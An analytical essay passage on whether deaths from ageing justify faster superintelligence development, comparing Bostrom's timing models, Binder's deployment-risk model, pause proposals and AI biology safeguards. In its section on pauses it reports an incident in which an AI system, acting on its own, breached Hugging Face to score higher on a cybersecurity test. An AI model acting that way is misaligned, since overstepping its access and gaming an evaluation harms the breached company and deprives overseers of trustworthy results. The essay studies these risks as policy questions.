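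Fable is available to everyone but has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. A medical researcher with access to Mythos uses a model with the same origins as the one that helps a programmer, and Anthropic relies on vetting and safeguards to prevent misuse.

Batin and colleagues also don't discuss the misuse of medical AI in their safety section. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it first released Fable 5 with a very broad filter on biology, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the filter's rules to specify in more detail which harmless uses were allowed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that this cut blocks by about 85 per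 cent, though the filter still barred dual-use work that can help people cure or kill, such as virology and toxicology.

These precautions show that Anthropic does not treat biology as a safe subject, though they don't prove that Fable could cause a catastrophe. Designing a vaccine and designing a biological weapon may require much of the same knowledge about viruses. An AI built to end disease would need more of this knowledge than most AIs, and even if its values were kind, it would have to recognise when a user was lying about why they wanted it.

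The origins of an AI might still make some difference. A company that earns its money from patients has different incentives from one that sells to armies, and it could train a general-purpose model to put patients' interests first. It might also have less reason to work in secret or race against a rival state. This is probably the best argument for the narrower claim that medical AI could be safer than military AI, but another company could still train a similar model for an army.

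## Do deaths from ageing justify building superintelligence sooner?

People who die of old age shortly before superintelligence arrives may miss the chance to live for centuries. Batin and colleagues write that each day of delay in building a superintelligence that reverses ageing results in 100,000 deaths, and they cite Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) as having shown this. Their practical advice is about how people can stay alive until superintelligence arrives, though their claim about delay sounds like an argument for building it as fast as possible.

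### Where does the daily death toll come from?

The figure of 100,000 is not in *Astronomical Waste*, where Bostrom counts people who could live in the future rather than people who are dying now. He imagines humanity settling the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours. If each of its ten trillion stars could support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives.

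Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of those future lives, while extinction would lose all of them. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

His answer is less clear-cut for *person-affecting* views, which count the interests of existing people but not the loss of people who might never be born. On these views, the people alive today have to survive, as well as humanity. Bostrom says that someone with such a view should weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. Batin and colleagues could have cited this part of the paper to support urgency, though it does not contain their figure either.

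They may have taken the number from Bostrom's story *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), which represents ageing as a dragon that eats 100,000 people a day until engineers build a missile to kill it. A week before the planned launch, the project's lead scientist tells the king that the missile is ready. Firing it at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back by about four years. The king tells her to check everything again.

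His caution makes sense even if he only counts deaths. Four years at 100,000 deaths a day is 146 million deaths, so a week of checks, during which 700,000 people would die, saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point. The king could build another missile after a miss, but nobody could try again after human extinction.

The figure of 100,000 deaths a day from ageing is plausible. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, so it would be a little under 60 per cent of the total. In the United States, whose population is older than the world's, more than three quarters of deaths occur at 65 or over.

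### Staying alive until AGI

Batin and colleagues consider that AGI might arrive within two decades of 2017 or by the end of the century. They mention a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would exceed humans at every task by 2062, and a pessimistic forecast in which AI remains narrow until 2075. Someone aged 40 in 2017 would be 85 in 2062 and 98 in 2075, so a few extra years of life could determine whether that person benefits from AGI.

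The two ways to help someone in this position are to bring AGI forward and to keep the person alive for longer. Batin and colleagues choose the second. They recommend joining patient organisations that fight ageing, signing up for cryonics, and storing data for digital immortality. The organisations would run trials, campaign politically, and help members arrange cryopreservation. The article does not call for weakening safety work or racing towards AGI.

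They do accept more risk in medicine. They suggest that individuals could play an important role by experimenting on themselves, as Elizabeth Parrish did with gene therapy, because they could try riskier treatments without the usual legal restrictions and costs. One person's experiment is weak evidence of whether a treatment slows ageing, since nobody knows how that person would have aged without it. But the danger falls mostly on the person who chose to take it, whereas a company that launches an unsafe superintelligence endangers everyone.

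Batin and colleagues promise "age-dependent strategies" in a heading but give everyone the same advice. An 85-year-old probably has more use for cryonics than for a drug that might reach pharmacies in 15 years, while a 30-year-old has time to wait for better evidence. They also point out that people who have money or foresight, or who live in a developed country, are more likely to benefit. Their remedy is to make more people aware of the options, which would not help those who cannot pay for them.

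### The book's case against delay

In the 2013 book, Turchin and Batin conclude that delaying technology only lengthens the period in which civilisation is vulnerable. But they also conclude that technology by itself raises the risk and that the main choice is political.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom makes a similar case against delay. He expects someone to build superintelligence eventually if it is possible, so humanity will probably have to take the gamble anyway. If advanced nanotechnology comes first, people must survive the dangers of both, whereas a superintelligence built first could help to control nanotechnology. He concludes that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

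The effect of waiting depends on the kind of risk. The chance of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic accumulates each year, so a longer wait increases it. The danger from a badly designed superintelligence comes mostly at launch, and waiting could reduce it by giving researchers time to improve the design.

In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), it is worth waiting as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly risk from other dangers. Suppose those dangers have a 0.5 per cent chance of destroying civilisation each year. If another year of research cut the risk at launch from 20 to 19 per cent, the chance of a safe launch would rise from 80 to 81 per cent, a gain of 1.25 per cent, so it would be better to wait. If the risk fell only from 5 to 4.8 per cent, the gain would be about 0.2 per cent, and it would be better to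 launch. Turchin and Batin's claim that delay "only" lengthens the vulnerable period is therefore true only if people learn little while they wait.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might not help, because such actors could use them to launch earlier instead of more safely. This partly supports Turchin and Batin's view that the choice is political, since it matters who decides when to launch.

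### How much safety must a year's delay buy?

A simple calculation, not taken from Batin or Bostrom, illustrates the trade-off. At 100,000 deaths a day, 36.5 million people would die during a year's delay, or about 0.445 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion. Extinction would kill everyone. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would therefore save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.445 percentage points.

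This assumes that superintelligence would end deaths from ageing as soon as it arrived, that nothing else would do so first, and that the delay would not increase other risks. Treatments would take time to reach everyone, but this matters less than it seems, because building superintelligence a year later would still delay the whole process by a year.

Some changes to the assumptions make delay more attractive. If an immediate launch had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, a fifth of the people who died because of the delay would probably have died anyway, and the break-even point would fall to about 0.36 points. At a 50 per cent risk, it would fall to about 0.22. The calculation also counts the death of a 90-year-old and the death of a child equally. This is reasonable if both would otherwise have lived for thousands of years, but if superintelligence added only a decade or two, the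 child would lose far more.

The average also hides a conflict between generations. A frail person with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year would accept a year's delay only if it cut the risk of catastrophe by roughly ten percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly risk of death is about 0.07 per cent, should accept the same delay for a cut of less than a tenth of a point. Batin and his co-authors appeal to everyone now alive, but the frail have more to gain from speed than the young and healthy.

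Counting future generations changes the answer much more. At the rate Bostrom gave in 2003, cutting the chance of extinction by 0.445 percentage points would justify a delay of over four million years instead of one year. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut that chance by one in a billion. Deaths from ageing are still terrible, but when future generations are counted this way, those deaths hardly affect the best date for superintelligence.

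### Surgery or Russian roulette?

More than two decades later, Bostrom (2026) works out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* what timing would be best for people who already exist. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison Yampolskiy and a co-author had made.

He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live for about another 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so *x* can be as high as 97 per cent. This limit is high largely because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence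 added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research gradually reduces the risk. In his basic model, the best wait in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after superintelligence. If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. With research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula recommends launching immediately at a 5 per cent risk, waiting about eight months at 20 per cent, and waiting just over nine years at 50 per cent.

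These waits are probably too short. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.76 per cent of the population a year, because many people are young and most of them will die decades from now. The model therefore overstates the deaths from a short delay about threefold. Using 0.76 per cent in the formula lengthens the wait at a 20 per cent risk from eight months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older, but several years seems more reasonable than eight months.

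Bostrom's first test also raises a moral problem. He notes that the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass the test, since the average would be 42 years (3 per cent of 1,400). Hardly anyone would approve of that, even though the average lifespan rises. People may be more willing to accept a gamble that everyone shares equally, but most of humanity has not agreed to one.

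In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom tries to weigh. Bostrom does not claim to have settled the matter. In a note posted with the paper, he says he had planned to analyse extinction risk from an impersonal perspective too, but left this out because of length.

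### Better medicine makes it easier to wait

Bostrom's more detailed models usually favour moving quickly until AGI is ready and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could learn most during the pause, because they could test the real system instead of guessing what it will be like.

He also argues that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, they might prefer to wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence. Fewer people would die during that wait than now die in ten years.

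This is a better argument for funding life extension than Batin and colleagues' claim that medical AI may be safer than military AI. A good geroprotector would mean fewer people died while superintelligence was delayed, whatever kind of AI came later. Cryonics could help similarly. If it had a 10 per cent chance of working, a person who signed up would lose about a tenth less by waiting.

The effect has limits. In one of his models, Bostrom assumes that deaths before AGI fall at once to the level expected after it. If people value future years 3 per cent less for each year they have to wait, the best pause becomes longer, but not dramatically. At 1.5 per cent, they would wait considerably longer when the remaining risk was high. Bostrom also doubts that AI just short of AGI will cut death rates quickly, because new medicines still need long trials.

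The futurist David Wood, who is part of the longevity movement, warns that despair over ageing makes people more tolerant of AI risk. Someone who sees superintelligence as the only escape from death has a reason to accept very poor odds. Batin and his co-authors give such people other things to hope for and work on. But they also describe every day of delay as 100,000 lost lives, which may encourage the tolerance Wood warns about.

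### Bans and pauses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American AI risk researchers, call for a global ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Bostrom, the ban would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay in which genetically engineered geniuses might work out how to build it safely.

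Batin and his co-authors share that eventual hope, and Turchin and Batin's example of a machine that calculates pi illustrates the same danger. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely disaster is. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is almost certain, and at a 99 per cent risk, launching would be a mistake even by Bostrom's first calculation, since 1 per cent of 1,400 years is only 14 years. Someone can therefore care as much as Batin does about deaths from ageing and still support a long ban.

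Yampolskiy, who helped edit the journal issue that included the 2017 article, called in 2026 for a permanent ban on superintelligence. A ban that exempted narrow AI would still allow the search for better drugs and biomarkers. But it would rule out the new bodies and uploaded minds of the last stage, and probably the revival of people in cryonic storage. Batin and his co-authors would find a permanent ban much harder to accept than a long delay.

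Shorter pauses became a serious possibility in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the reaction after an AI system acting on its own breached the AI company Hugging Face to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. The dilemma is that every company might be safer if all of them slowed down, but a company that slows down alone could lose its lead.

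Anthropic announced temporary changes to its pace in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. His complaint fits Turchin and Batin's view that the main choice is political, though they were more sceptical of delay.

A company could still pause alone, for example by delaying the main training run of its next model for six weeks to improve security and alignment. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up some of its lead this way, because such a pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up. However, he expects a pause to bring more benefit after AGI is ready than before a training run.

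If superintelligence arrived six weeks later as a result, the delay would mean 4.2 million more deaths, at 100,000 a day. On the simple calculation above, the company would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.05 percentage points to make up for this. The real delay could be much shorter if the company's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continued. A delay of only three days would mean 300,000 more deaths, and a reduction of about 0.004 percentage points would be enough.
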